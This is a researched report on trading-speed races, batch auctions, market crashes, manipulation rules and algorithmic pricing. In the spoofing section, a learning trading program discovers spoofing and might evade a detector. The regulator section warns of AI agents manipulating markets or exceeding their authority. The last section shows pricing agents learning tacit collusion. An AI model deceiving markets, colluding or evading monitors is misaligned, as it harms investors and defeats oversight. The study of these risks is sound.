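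The 17% assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving. The global figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. Budish is also a co-inventor of the remedy that these estimates support. But it takes little modelling to establish that the races exist, because the exchange's own records show who tried and who was too late. On these figures, the problem is big enough to matter to a large fund but not to a household saving for retirement.

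### Batches, delays and lotteries

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, which would execute orders together at the end of each short interval, perhaps a tenth of a second long. In the example, the market maker has the rest of the interval to cancel. If it doesn't, the four other firms have to outbid each other for its shares. A firm that bids £10.05 loses to one that bids £10.06, so the market maker gets about what the shares are worth. Markets Media's *Batch Auctions Combat HFT* reports Budish's claim that this turns competition on speed into competition on price.

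Speed still helps a little. A firm 10 microseconds faster than its rivals has an advantage only when news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of an interval. If intervals last a tenth of a second, that happens one time in 10,000.

Batching has drawbacks too. *Market Lens* (2022), a paper from Citadel Securities, one of the world's largest market makers, points out that traders can't see firm quotes and must wait for the next auction to learn whether their orders went through. The exchange also needs a new way to divide shares when traders want more than are available at the auction price. If it divides them in proportion to order size, traders can gain by asking for more than they want.

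Speed bumps are a smaller change. A uniform speed bump delays every message by the same amount, so the five messages in the example still arrive in the same order. It helps only if the exchange uses the delay to do something useful. IEX, an American exchange, delays messages by 350 microseconds and uses the time to update certain orders whose prices it sets automatically from other exchanges' quotes. This makes those orders safer, but it doesn't protect quotes that market makers have to cancel themselves.

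An asymmetric speed bump delays only orders that would trade against an existing quote. Cancellations are not delayed, so a market maker that reacts within the delay can withdraw an outdated quote before a faster trader exploits it. But market makers can also use the delay to avoid trading with ordinary investors. If a pension fund buys the same share on several exchanges at once, market makers on the delayed exchange can see the other purchases and withdraw their quotes before the fund's order arrives.

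Regulators have disagreed about whether that is fair. Aquilina and colleagues list five speed-bump proposals from 2015 to 2019 and find no broad consensus. The US Securities and Exchange Commission rejected one of them, a four-millisecond asymmetric delay at Cboe's EDGA exchange, in 2020, but the futures regulator had let ICE Futures introduce a similar delay for gold and silver. Evidence from Canada is also split. After TSX Alpha introduced an asymmetric delay in 2015, Chen, Foley and colleagues found that it harmed the wider market, but Anderson and colleagues at the Bank of Canada found no effect on market-wide trading costs.

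A lottery would put messages that arrive close together into random order. That would make a one-microsecond lead worthless, so it should end the spending on speed, but the market maker in the example would still have only a 1 in 5 chance of cancelling in time, and investors would still pay the full £50. A lottery would also give firms a reason to send duplicate orders. If the four snipers each sent ten orders, the cancellation's chance of coming first would fall from 1 in 5 to 1 in 41. The exchange would have to limit each firm to one entry and check that no firm was posing as several. In London, where the random delays already amount to a small lottery, Aquilina and colleagues found no sign of firms sending copies through several accounts. They guess that the exchange would easily notice.

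### Taiwan's switch to continuous trading

Real tests of batching are rare because nearly all large exchanges trade continuously. The Taiwan Stock Exchange was the only one of the world's 20 largest that didn't, until it replaced its five-second auctions with continuous trading on 23 March 2020. Between 2010 and 2014 it had shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to 5, and *Call auction frequency and market quality* (Twu and Wang, 2018) found that the market improved overall as the interval shrank.

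*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) found that trading became more expensive after the 2020 switch, as the theory predicts, but Citadel Securities found that trading became cheaper.

| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison market | South Korea, matched share by share | Hong Kong as a whole |
| Periods compared | November 2019–January 2020 with May–July 2020 | The year before the switch with the year after |
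| Measure of trading cost | Gap between trade prices and the midpoint of quotes | Price volatility over two minutes |
| Change in that measure | Up 5.1% relative to Korea | Down about 5.5%, or 18% relative to Hong Kong |
| Shares on offer | Down 3.4% at the best prices (weak evidence) | More than doubled over the best five prices |

Indriawan and colleagues split the cost of trading into two parts. The first is how far the price moves against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade, which should rise if snipers are picking off old quotes. It rose by 36% relative to Korea, so about 27% of the new level came with the switch, close to the 31% that races accounted for in London. The second part, what remains to cover the market maker's other costs and its profit, fell by 11%, perhaps because market makers no longer had to wait up to five seconds to get rid of unwanted shares. The first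 effect was larger for heavily traded shares, while the two cancelled out for the least traded.

The net effect is modest. A 5.1% rise in a spread of about 22 basis points adds roughly NT$11 to the cost of a NT$100,000 round trip, compared with NT$300 for Taiwan's tax on the sale alone.

An auction has no publicly quoted spread, so Citadel Securities used short-term volatility as a stand-in, reasoning that trades bounce between the buying price and the selling price, and a smaller bounce means a smaller spread. Two-minute volatility fell from 0.0147% to 0.0139%. Multiplying the difference by a year's trading (1.3 trillion shares at an average of NT$53) gives a saving of about NT$550 million. Allowing for the greater number of shares on offer raises it to as much as NT$1.36 billion.

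Using volatility as a stand-in for the spread is the weakest step. Over two minutes, a price also moves because the value of the share has changed, so volatility can fall while the spread rises. The volatility figure also seems too low to represent the spread. It is 0.0147%, or about 1.5 basis points, while Indriawan and colleagues put the average quoted spread before the switch at 23 basis points for the 100 largest companies, using the unfilled orders that the exchange published after each auction. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain a fifteenfold gap.

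The figures on shares offered are harder to dismiss. Citadel Securities counted about 600,000 shares at the best five prices before the switch and 1.3 million after it, with no comparable change in Hong Kong. The small decline in the other study concerns only the best price, so both findings can be true. A large fund that buys through several price levels may have benefited in a way the spread doesn't measure.

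Citadel Securities also counts higher trading volume as a benefit. Volume rose by 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong. Citadel Securities reports the difference as an additional 15%, but Taiwan's volume rose only about 8% relative to Hong Kong's (1.95 divided by 1.80). Some of the extra trades may be the snipers' own. Indriawan and colleagues also found that volume rose, and they think latency arbitrage is the likely reason.

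The pandemic complicates both studies, since the switch came in the middle of a worldwide crash. Indriawan and colleagues handle this better than Citadel Securities, which compared whole years that include the crash. They chose a market of similar size where the early response to the virus was also similar, matched individual companies, and left out February to April in their main analysis. Putting those months back didn't change the direction of the results. Korea isn't a perfect control, because it banned short selling in March 2020. Such bans tend to widen spreads, so this would probably make Taiwan's increase look smaller than it was.

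The evidence on trading costs favours Indriawan and colleagues. Citadel Securities, which makes its money in continuous markets, had an obvious stake in the answer. Taiwan tested five-second auctions, though, whereas the reformers want intervals of a fraction of a second. Shorter intervals should keep most of the protection against snipers while making it easier for market makers to adjust their holdings. If Twu and Wang are right that 5-second intervals worked better than 25-second ones, the best interval may well be somewhere between zero and 5 seconds, but we can't determine it from either 2020 study.

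Exchanges have little reason to experiment because they earn money from trading volume. Indriawan and colleagues suggest this is why so few have tried batch auctions. At the time of their paper, Cboe was the only American operator with permission to run them, on one of its smaller exchanges, and it planned to keep continuous trading alongside them.

### The puzzle at kernelCTF

Google's kernelCTF programme pays researchers who break into a machine running the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. To prove they have done so, they steal a "flag", a secret string of characters, from a server Google has set up. Google pays only for the first submission against each version of its main target, and it replaces the version every two to four weeks. An early edition of the rules offered $21,337 plus up to $50,000 in bonuses. Teams with a working exploit therefore wait for the next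 version and race to submit first.

Before attacking the server, each entrant had to solve a computational puzzle that was meant to take a few seconds. Jane Street's *Really low latency multipliers and cryptographic puzzles* explains a famous puzzle of this type. The solver starts with 2 and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder on division by a number n after each squaring. With n = 33 and five squarings, the results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, so the answer is 4. Each step needs the previous result, so splitting the work among a thousand computers would not make it faster.

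Whoever sets the puzzle can check an answer quickly by using the factors of n. Here 33 = 3 × 11, and (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. Five squarings raise 2 to the power 2⁵ = 32, and 32 leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 20. The setter therefore only has to work out 2¹², which is 4,096 and leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody without the factors can take this shortcut.

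Such a puzzle fixes the number of steps but not the time each step takes, so an entrant with faster hardware finishes sooner. In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest set one that was supposed to take 35 years to solve. Bernard Fabrot solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary processor. A few weeks later, a group called Cryptophage announced that it had needed only two months with reprogrammable chips.

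The same thing happened at kernelCTF, on a scale of seconds. Timothy Herchen, who worked on the puzzle for one team, described the race in a 2025 blog post, *Beating Google's kernelCTF PoW using AVX512*. The puzzle took about four seconds with ordinary software, and rivals' times suggested that some already had something faster. Herchen cut the time to about a fifth of a second by rewriting the calculation for instructions on recent server processors that handle several numbers at once. The team won an $82,000 bounty. According to the team's summary for the security conference Hexacon, *An RbTree Family Drama* (2025), the exploit worked against major Linux distributions as well as Google's own targets.

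Google dropped the puzzle in May 2025, which removed one thing to optimise. But as long as only the first submission earns money, teams can still gain by speeding up the network connection, the exploit and the submission form. The waiting may also be bad for everyone else, because a team that has found a new flaw has a reason to keep it secret until it wins a slot, since reporting it early would get it fixed.

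Google's rules do address one related race. A researcher who has found an unpatched flaw can submit the flag with a digital fingerprint of the exploit file and reveal the file later. The fingerprint proves what the researcher had without revealing it, and for seven days it protects the researcher against someone who learns of the same flaw elsewhere and submits it first.

### Drawing lots at hacking contests

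TyphoonPwn, another contest for breaking into software, randomly draws the order in which entrants make their attempts. In 2026, its Linux category offered $70,000, $35,000 and $17,500 to the first three entrants who succeeded, then closed. Each entrant had three attempts within 30 minutes and could repair the exploit between attempts. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) also describes a random draw for the order of attempts at that larger contest.

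STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes one entrant's experience of a competition. Lee Jia Jie, an intern at the Singapore security company, used AI to find a flaw in how Linux schedules network traffic. The finished exploit worked in all ten rehearsals, taking between 9 and 111 seconds. Lee drew the eighth of eleven slots. By mid-afternoon on the day of the competition, three other entrants had won, and nobody ever ran Lee's entry.

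If all eleven exploits worked, each entrant had a 3/11 chance of a prize before the draw and an expected payout of about $11,100. Making an exploit seconds faster would have changed neither figure, so the draw stopped the kind of race seen at kernelCTF. But it also ignored quality. An entrant with a good place in the queue could fix a clumsy exploit between attempts and win ahead of someone with an elegant exploit and a low place. The organisers announced the order a day ahead and let people withdraw, so an unlucky entrant could take a valuable flaw elsewhere, though Lee submitted anyway.

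A draw can't slow down the search for flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (2026) reports that an AI system called KyleBot independently reported Lee's flaw two days before the contest. The flaw had been in Linux for two or three years. People who use similar tools on the same code are likely to find the same flaws at about the same time, and the first to report one can make the others' work worthless before an organiser holds the draw.

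### Appointment scalpers

Batching and lotteries work better together where there are no market makers. Many public offices release free appointments online, such as for visas or driving licences, first come, first served. Scalpers use software to book them within moments, under invented names if necessary. When a customer pays, the scalper cancels the booking and instantly rebooks the slot in the customer's name. An identity check at the counter doesn't prevent this, because the booking is in the customer's name by then.

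*How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments with Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2021) proposes collecting applications over a period and then assigning the slots at random. Cancelled slots go into the next draw. A scalper can still win a slot under a false name, but can no longer transfer it to a customer by cancelling and rebooking. If 30 people apply for that slot in the next draw, the customer has a 1 in 30 chance of getting it, the same as anyone who paid nothing. In laboratory experiments, scalping was profitable under first come, first served and unprofitable under the batch system, as the paper's theory predicted.

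The identity check is essential. If officials admitted anyone with a booking number, a scalper could enter many invented applicants in the draw and sell the slots they won. People also have to wait for the draw, which matters most to those who need a passport urgently.

### Paying to go first on a blockchain

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that no single company controls. On Ethereum, one of the largest, new transactions are publicly visible while they wait for someone with the right to add the next block (originally a miner, now a validator) to choose which to include and in what order. That order can determine who makes money. If a token costs less on one Ethereum exchange than on another, the trader whose transaction comes first takes the profit from buying it on the cheaper exchange and selling it on the other.

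In *Flash Boys 2.0* (2019), Daian and colleagues documented bots competing for these openings by watching each other's public bids and offering higher fees. They called these contests priority gas auctions, after "gas", Ethereum's unit for fees. If an opening is worth $1,000, two bots will keep outbidding each other until the fee nears $1,000, so much of the profit goes to the miner. Bidding wastes less on hardware than a pure speed race, but the losing transactions often went into the block too, where they failed, took up space and still cost their senders a fee. Daian and colleagues also warned that if transaction order became valuable enough, miners might profit from rewriting past blocks.

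Several rules for ordering transactions have been tried since.

- **Sealed bids.** From 2021 a service called Flashbots let bots send their bids to miners privately, so that losing bids stayed off the blockchain. Weintraub, Torres and colleagues (2022) found that miners gained from the change while the bots' profits fell. Ethereum now relies heavily on specialist firms that assemble blocks and bid to have validators use them, and a few of these firms produce most blocks.
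- **First come, first served.** Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, processed transactions in order of arrival, and bots responded by competing to reach its server sooner, as traders do in London.
- **Selling a head start.** In April 2025 Arbitrum began auctioning the right to skip a 200-millisecond delay that applies to everyone else, one minute at a time. The scheme, called Timeboost, is an asymmetric speed bump with the exemption for sale.
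- **Batch auctions.** CoW Protocol, a trading service on Ethereum, collects orders and settles trades in the same pair of tokens at a common price, so their order within the batch doesn't matter. Firms compete to find the best settlement, which leaves traders dependent on that competition staying healthy.

Messias and Torres (2025) found that two bidders won more than 90% of Timeboost's auctions in its first months. About 22% of the transactions sent through the fast lane failed, a sign that bots were still sending speculative transactions. Competition in the auctions and Arbitrum's revenue from them both declined over time.

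## How do exchanges and regulators contain trading programs that manipulate or crash markets?

Batch auctions and lotteries remove the reward for being slightly faster than a rival. They do much less to stop a program that keeps selling after the buyers have gone, or one that places orders to mislead other traders. American regulators built most of their defences against such programs after 6 May 2010, when share prices fell by 5 to 6% in under five minutes and recovered within about another fifteen minutes.

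### The flash crash

At 2:32 that afternoon, the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulate shares and futures, published the official report that September. They concluded that the sale set off the crash when traders were already nervous.

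The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. But volume is a poor measure of how many people want to buy. If one trading firm sells 1,000 contracts to another, which sells them to a third, volume rises by 2,000 and the program sells 180 more, even though nobody has bought the contracts to keep. According to the report, high-frequency traders passed contracts around like this. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but added only about 200 to their holdings.

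Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every account in *The Flash Crash* to study the firms that normally buy from a seller and resell within the day. Together these firms never held more than a net 6,000 contracts, so a sale of 75,000 needed other buyers, who don't watch prices second by second. The high-frequency traders among these firms responded to price changes much as they had on the three previous days, so the crash didn't require them to malfunction or change strategy.

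By 2:45:28 there were buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-mini contracts, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. Software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then paused trading for five seconds, as it does when a chain of automatic orders would move the price more than six index points. Traders could place and cancel orders during the pause, but no orders executed until the exchange reopened with an auction, so in effect it switched briefly to a batch auction. Prices steadied and then rose.

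Many individual shares were still falling. Shares in the consultancy Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then recovered to $39.51 by 2:50. Market makers had to post quotes at all times, and some did so with "stub quotes" at prices nobody was meant to trade at, such as one cent. When the real bids disappeared, automatic sell orders executed against the stub quotes. More than a quarter of exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of investments that trade like shares, briefly lost over half their value, according to SEC testimony. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, and the SEC banned stub quotes later that year.

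A market-wide halt already existed but did not take effect. Schapiro (2010), then chair of the SEC, told senators that the Dow Jones index had fallen 9.16% from the previous day's close, which was not enough to trigger it.

### Disputed causes

Waddell & Reed replied that its sale was only 1% of the day's E-mini volume and that the market normally absorbs such trades easily, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. That is a weak defence because the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, and the market's usual middlemen would hold only 6,000.

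The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen have a better argument for the firm. E-minis and SPY, an ETF that follows the same index, normally stay at matching prices because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that this link broke before the worst of the crash, and that the firm sold most of its contracts afterwards. At one point E-minis were on offer for over 1% less than buyers were bidding for SPY. Yueshen estimates that this cost the firm between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, and calls it a victim. The firm can also be part of the cause, because its program was not instructed to take prices into account, and a person might well have stopped selling at those prices.

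In 2015 the American authorities also blamed Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, alleging that he had placed large sell orders that he never intended to execute, a tactic called spoofing. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, checked whether large orders well away from the current price affect later prices. They found almost no effect, and concluded that Sarao was "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but the plea doesn't settle what caused the crash.

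Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause ended the crash. Published reports of SPY trades had become increasingly delayed. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began labelling them as late, and the recovery started immediately. Traders may have returned because they could again tell which prices were current. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and the labelling began so soon after the pause that it is hard to separate their effects.

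### Price bands and trading pauses

From June 2010, American exchanges paused any S&P 500 share that moved 10% within five minutes. A single mistaken trade could set this off. The replacement, which began in April 2013 and is called Limit Up–Limit Down, blocks such trades instead. For a large company's share that has been trading at about $100, it works like this for most of the day:

1. The system averages the last five minutes of trades to get a reference price, here $100.
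2. It sets a band 5% either side, so nobody can trade below $95 or above $105.
3. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $95 and finds no buyers, a 15-second countdown begins. Trading continues normally if buyers take those offers or the sellers withdraw them in time.
4. Otherwise, trading in that share stops on every exchange for at least five minutes and restarts with an auction.

Smaller companies have wider price bands. A second set of rules halts the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous close, and again at 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. A 7% fall triggered the halt four times in March 2020.

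Halts can also speed up the fall they are meant to interrupt, which economists call the magnet effect. Suppose trading halts when the index is down 7%. The index is down 6%, and a fund needs to raise cash by evening. If the fund waits, a halt may lock it in, so it sells at once and pushes the index closer to 7%. In an extreme case in January 2016, China's rules halted trading for 15 minutes at 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The two limits were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had to hurry. On 7 January the index hit the first limit soon after the opening, then fell through the second within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rules after four days.

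The American evidence is better, but mixed. An industry working group concluded that the March 2020 halts had calmed the market without doing harm, but exchanges helped run the group, and nobody can observe the same days without halts. *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that Nasdaq traders changed their behaviour in anticipation of pauses in single shares. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped traders find a new price, but afterwards prices were more volatile and spreads were wider.

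Pausing many securities separately makes ETFs harder to value, because some of their holdings may have stopped trading. On 24 August 2015, there were 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, which weakened the same kind of link between markets that Menkveld and Yueshen think failed in 2010. Price bands reliably prevent one-cent trades in a $40 share, but the case that pauses calm traders is weaker.

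### Checks before an order reaches the market

A trading pause begins only after prices have moved. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to screen orders before they reach the exchange. Their automatic controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, look like duplicates, or have an implausible price or size. Before the rule, some brokers let clients send orders straight to the exchange under the broker's name with no checks.

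The rule already applied to Knight Capital, one of the largest American share traders, when its trading system malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's later order against the firm, Knight had updated the program that split customers' orders into smaller ones, but a technician failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. That server still held a function Knight had not used since 2003, and the signal meant to activate the new code activated the old function instead. The function was designed to send out small orders until the customer's order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, so the function kept sending orders.

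In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders turned into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

Knight's controls checked customers' orders going into the program but not the orders it sent out. The account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but the firm didn't treat such messages as alerts. During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers too.

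Knight Capital paid a $12 million penalty in 2013, in the SEC's first case under its market access rule. The rule already required a limit at the last step before orders reached the exchange, and a working one would have stopped most of Knight's loss. The SEC established that the limit was missing only after the loss had occurred.

### Europe's controls

The European Union's MiFID II rules, which took effect in 2018, require firms to test their trading algorithms away from the live market before using them, and to monitor them in real time with alerts within five seconds. Firms must also have a kill switch that cancels all their unexecuted orders at once. Exchanges must have one too, in case a firm loses control of its own system.

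The rules also required exchanges to limit each participant's ratio of orders to trades, calculated as the number of orders divided by the number of trades, minus one. A firm that sends 1,000 orders and makes ten trades has a ratio of 99. Such a limit discourages floods of messages but is a crude test for manipulation. It can catch a market maker that honestly updates its quotes all day and miss someone who places a few large deceptive orders.

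Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU. They were in force on 2 May 2022, when a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares mistakenly created an order to sell $444 billion. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm designed to sell it gradually over the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. Several European indices fell sharply. The checks that failed relied on the trader reading a pop-up that listed 711 warnings but could be dismissed without scrolling past the first 18. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million.

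### Spoofing and the problem of intent

Size limits do little to stop a program whose deceptive orders are all of plausible size. Suppose buyers are bidding $100.00 for a contract and sellers are asking $100.10. A spoofer offers ten contracts at $100.10, then bids for 1,000 at $99.90. Other traders take the large bid as a sign of demand and buy the ten contracts. The spoofer then cancels the large bid, having sold each contract for ten cents more than buyers were originally bidding.

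The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits spoofing in American futures markets and defines it as bidding or offering "with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Lawmakers couldn't ban all cancelling, because honest market makers cancel most of their orders. The market maker in the earlier speed race cancelled the moment news arrived from Chicago. Its cancellation and a spoofer's can look identical on the exchange's records, even though the spoofer planned to cancel from the start.

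Prosecutors therefore have to infer the plan. In the first criminal trial under the law, in 2015, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia. About 36% of his small orders on the CME executed, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. The programmer who wrote the software testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act as decoys.

When a program discovers spoofing by itself, there is no such witness. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) put a trading program into a simulated market and rewarded it only for profit. The program used reinforcement learning, meaning it tried actions and repeated those that made money. Spoofing was the most profitable strategy available, and the program found it without being told to deceive.

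In the United States, the CFTC's 2013 guidance says spoofing requires more than recklessness, so a firm that didn't know what its program was doing would probably not be guilty of it. Intent is easier to argue if staff noticed the pattern and left the program running. The CFTC can also punish poor supervision, and its broader ban on manipulation covers reckless conduct. But liability still depends on what people at the firm knew or should have checked, which gives a firm some reason not to monitor its programs too closely.

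The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals, and a regulator doesn't have to prove intent. This suits learning programs better than a rule that requires intent, although someone still has to decide when a cancelled order was misleading. Byrd trained a program to recognise spoofing from examples and used it to penalise a trading program that was spoofing. The trading program then stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though less so. The risk, as in Goodhart's law, is that a stronger learner will find deceptive patterns the recogniser doesn't penalise.

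### Jane Street's index options in India

Traders can manipulate a market with real trades as well as with orders they cancel. On 3 July 2025, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) accused the American trading firm Jane Street of moving an index with real trades to profit from options on it. *Jane Street and the Expiry Day Trap* (Kansal, 2025) counts 18 days between January 2023 and March 2025 on which SEBI says the firm did this, all of them days when options expired.

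The index was Bank Nifty, which follows Indian bank shares. A put option gains value when the index falls, and a call option gains when it rises. SEBI's main example is 17 January 2024:

- In the morning, Jane Street bought a net ₹43.7 billion of bank shares and futures, more than anyone else, according to SteelEye's *Jain Street Fine*. SEBI alleges that this held the index up, which made puts cheaper and calls dearer.
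- Meanwhile the firm bought puts and sold calls, building a bet on a fall equivalent to about ₹321 billion of the index.
- From late morning it sold the shares and futures again, and the index fell.

According to SEBI, the firm lost about ₹0.6 billion on the shares and futures and made ₹7.3 billion on the options. The scheme could work because the options market was much larger than the market that set its prices. Turnover in Bank Nifty options that day was 353 times turnover in the underlying shares, after adjusting for the options' sensitivity to the index. SEBI also alleged a second pattern, in which the firm traded heavily just before the close to influence the value at which options expired.

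SEBI put the unlawful gains at ₹48.4 billion. That is about 13% of the ₹365 billion ($4.3 billion) that Jane Street made from Indian trading over the period, according to Fortune (2025).

Jane Street denies manipulation and says the trades were ordinary index arbitrage, meaning buying an index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Its lawyer told the Securities Appellate Tribunal that the bank shares rose while the firm was selling (Deccan Chronicle, *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court*, 2026). The firm also argues that earlier reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). But Outlook Business' *Sebi vs Jane Street* describes the exchange's review as limited to a handful of shares in the first hour of trading.

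The position sizes don't fit the arbitrage explanation well. The two sides of a hedged arbitrage roughly match, but this options position was more than seven times the share purchases, so most of it was a bet that the index would fall. Such a bet is legal, so the case depends on whether Jane Street made the morning purchases to get a better price on it. Evidence that shares rose while Jane Street sold doesn't settle this, since they might have risen further without the sales.

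SEBI began changing the rules before it accused Jane Street. In October 2024 it announced measures against what it considered excessive trading on expiry days, including larger minimum contracts and a limit of one weekly index option per exchange, which ended the weekly Bank Nifty contracts. From October 2025 it also capped each participant's net index-options position during the day at ₹50 billion, which exchanges check at random times. Jane Street's alleged position on 17 January 2024 was over six times that cap. The cap doesn't depend on intent, so it restricts a learning program and a human trader alike, but it applies to each entity separately, and SEBI's order named four linked Jane Street companies. In September 2026 SEBI acted against two related Indian firms over a similar pattern in smaller, less traded shares, according to The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi'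 Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

SEBI lifted its ban on Jane Street after the firm deposited the disputed gains in escrow, but by early October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. Its appeal has so far been about access to evidence, specifically full order logs with times, prices and counterparties. SEBI replied that the counterparties were irrelevant because it alleged no collusion with them, and that its investigation was still under way. On 21 October 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on the request, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026).

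### What regulators have said about AI traders

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) considered what might happen if AI systems traded with little supervision, which did not yet appear to be common. If many firms use the same few models or data sources, they may hold similar positions and sell together in a crisis, as the automatic orders did in 2010. The paper also warns that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely, and that manipulation or collusion might emerge "without the human manager's intention or awareness".

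The Bank of England pointed to existing bans on manipulation and to Britain's regime for holding named senior managers responsible, and proposed no new trading rules. It planned to monitor developments through surveys and supervision. About half the firms in its 2024 survey had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, which makes it harder for a senior manager to notice when a model has learned to manipulate the market.

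A parliamentary committee later criticised this approach as "wait-and-see" and recommended AI-specific stress tests. Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden rejected the description in a letter published in April 2026. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was running simulations focused on herding and working with other countries to understand how AI agents might affect trading.

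Securities regulators have mostly applied existing duties to AI tools. In February 2025 SEBI made the firms it regulates solely responsible for the output of any AI they use, whether they built it or bought it. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers, warned in December 2025 that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond their intended authority, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors or markets. It suggested that firms consider restricting what agents can do and keeping records of their actions. A hard limit on an agent's orders works even when nobody understands why the agent placed them, though neither limits nor records identify which trades are manipulative.

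## Can rules stop algorithms that learn not to compete?

A limit on a trading agent's orders can contain the damage one program does, but it doesn't stop two sellers' programs from learning not to undercut each other. Economists call it tacit collusion when rivals keep prices away from the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Tacit collusion breaks the assumption that rivals decide independently, and it is legal in the United States and many other countries.

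### Why high prices can last without an agreement

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market that later experiments have reused. Two firms sell similar products that cost 1 to make. If both charge 1.47, neither can earn more by changing only its own price, so this is the competitive price. If both charge 1.92, together they earn as much as a monopolist who owned both. The table shows profits per period with 100 potential customers.

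| Firm's price | Rival's price | Firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.65 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 19.7 |

At 1.92, each firm can gain 7.2 by cutting its price to 1.65. If they traded only once, both would be tempted to cut. But suppose they trade repeatedly, and each expects the other to answer any cut by charging 1.47 from then on. A cut then brings 7.2 now and costs 11.5 in every later period. If a firm values profit in the next period at δ times profit today, high prices can last when

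δ ≥ (41.0 − 33.8) / (41.0 − 22.3) ≈ 0.39

A firm that changes its prices daily values tomorrow's profit almost as much as today's, so it easily meets this condition. The two firms don't have to communicate.

American law makes price-fixing agreements illegal but generally not high prices that arise this way. Courts look for communication between the firms, as Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) explain in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*. One reason is that a remedy is hard to devise, since a court can order managers to stop meeting but can hardly order a shop to ignore its competitors' prices. Another reason is that tacit collusion seemed difficult for people to achieve. In older laboratory experiments it was common with two sellers, rare with three and almost unknown with four or more, although some recent experiments have found more of it.

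### How two programs learned to collude

Calvano and colleagues gave each firm a pricing program that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each program could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of a situation and a price. For each combination, the program kept an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total present and future profit from charging price a in situation s.

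After charging a price, the program updated one estimate:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. In an invented example, α is 0.15, the discount factor δ is 0.95 and both firms are charging 1.92. The program's estimate is 675 for staying at 1.92 and 680 for cutting to 1.65, so it cuts and earns 41. Its rival then lowers its price too, and the best estimate in the new situation is only 600. The estimate for cutting becomes 0.85 × 680 + 0.15 × (41 + 0.95 × 600), or about 670. This is below the 675 for staying, so the next time both prices are 1.92, the program will leave its price alone.

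The programs began by choosing prices at random and experimented less as time passed. Nobody told them to collude, and they knew nothing about the market beforehand. The researchers let them play until neither had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods, then measured the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A gain of 0% means full competition and a gain of 100% means full collusion. The average gain was 70% to 90% across a wide range of learning and experimentation settings. In the main example, it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

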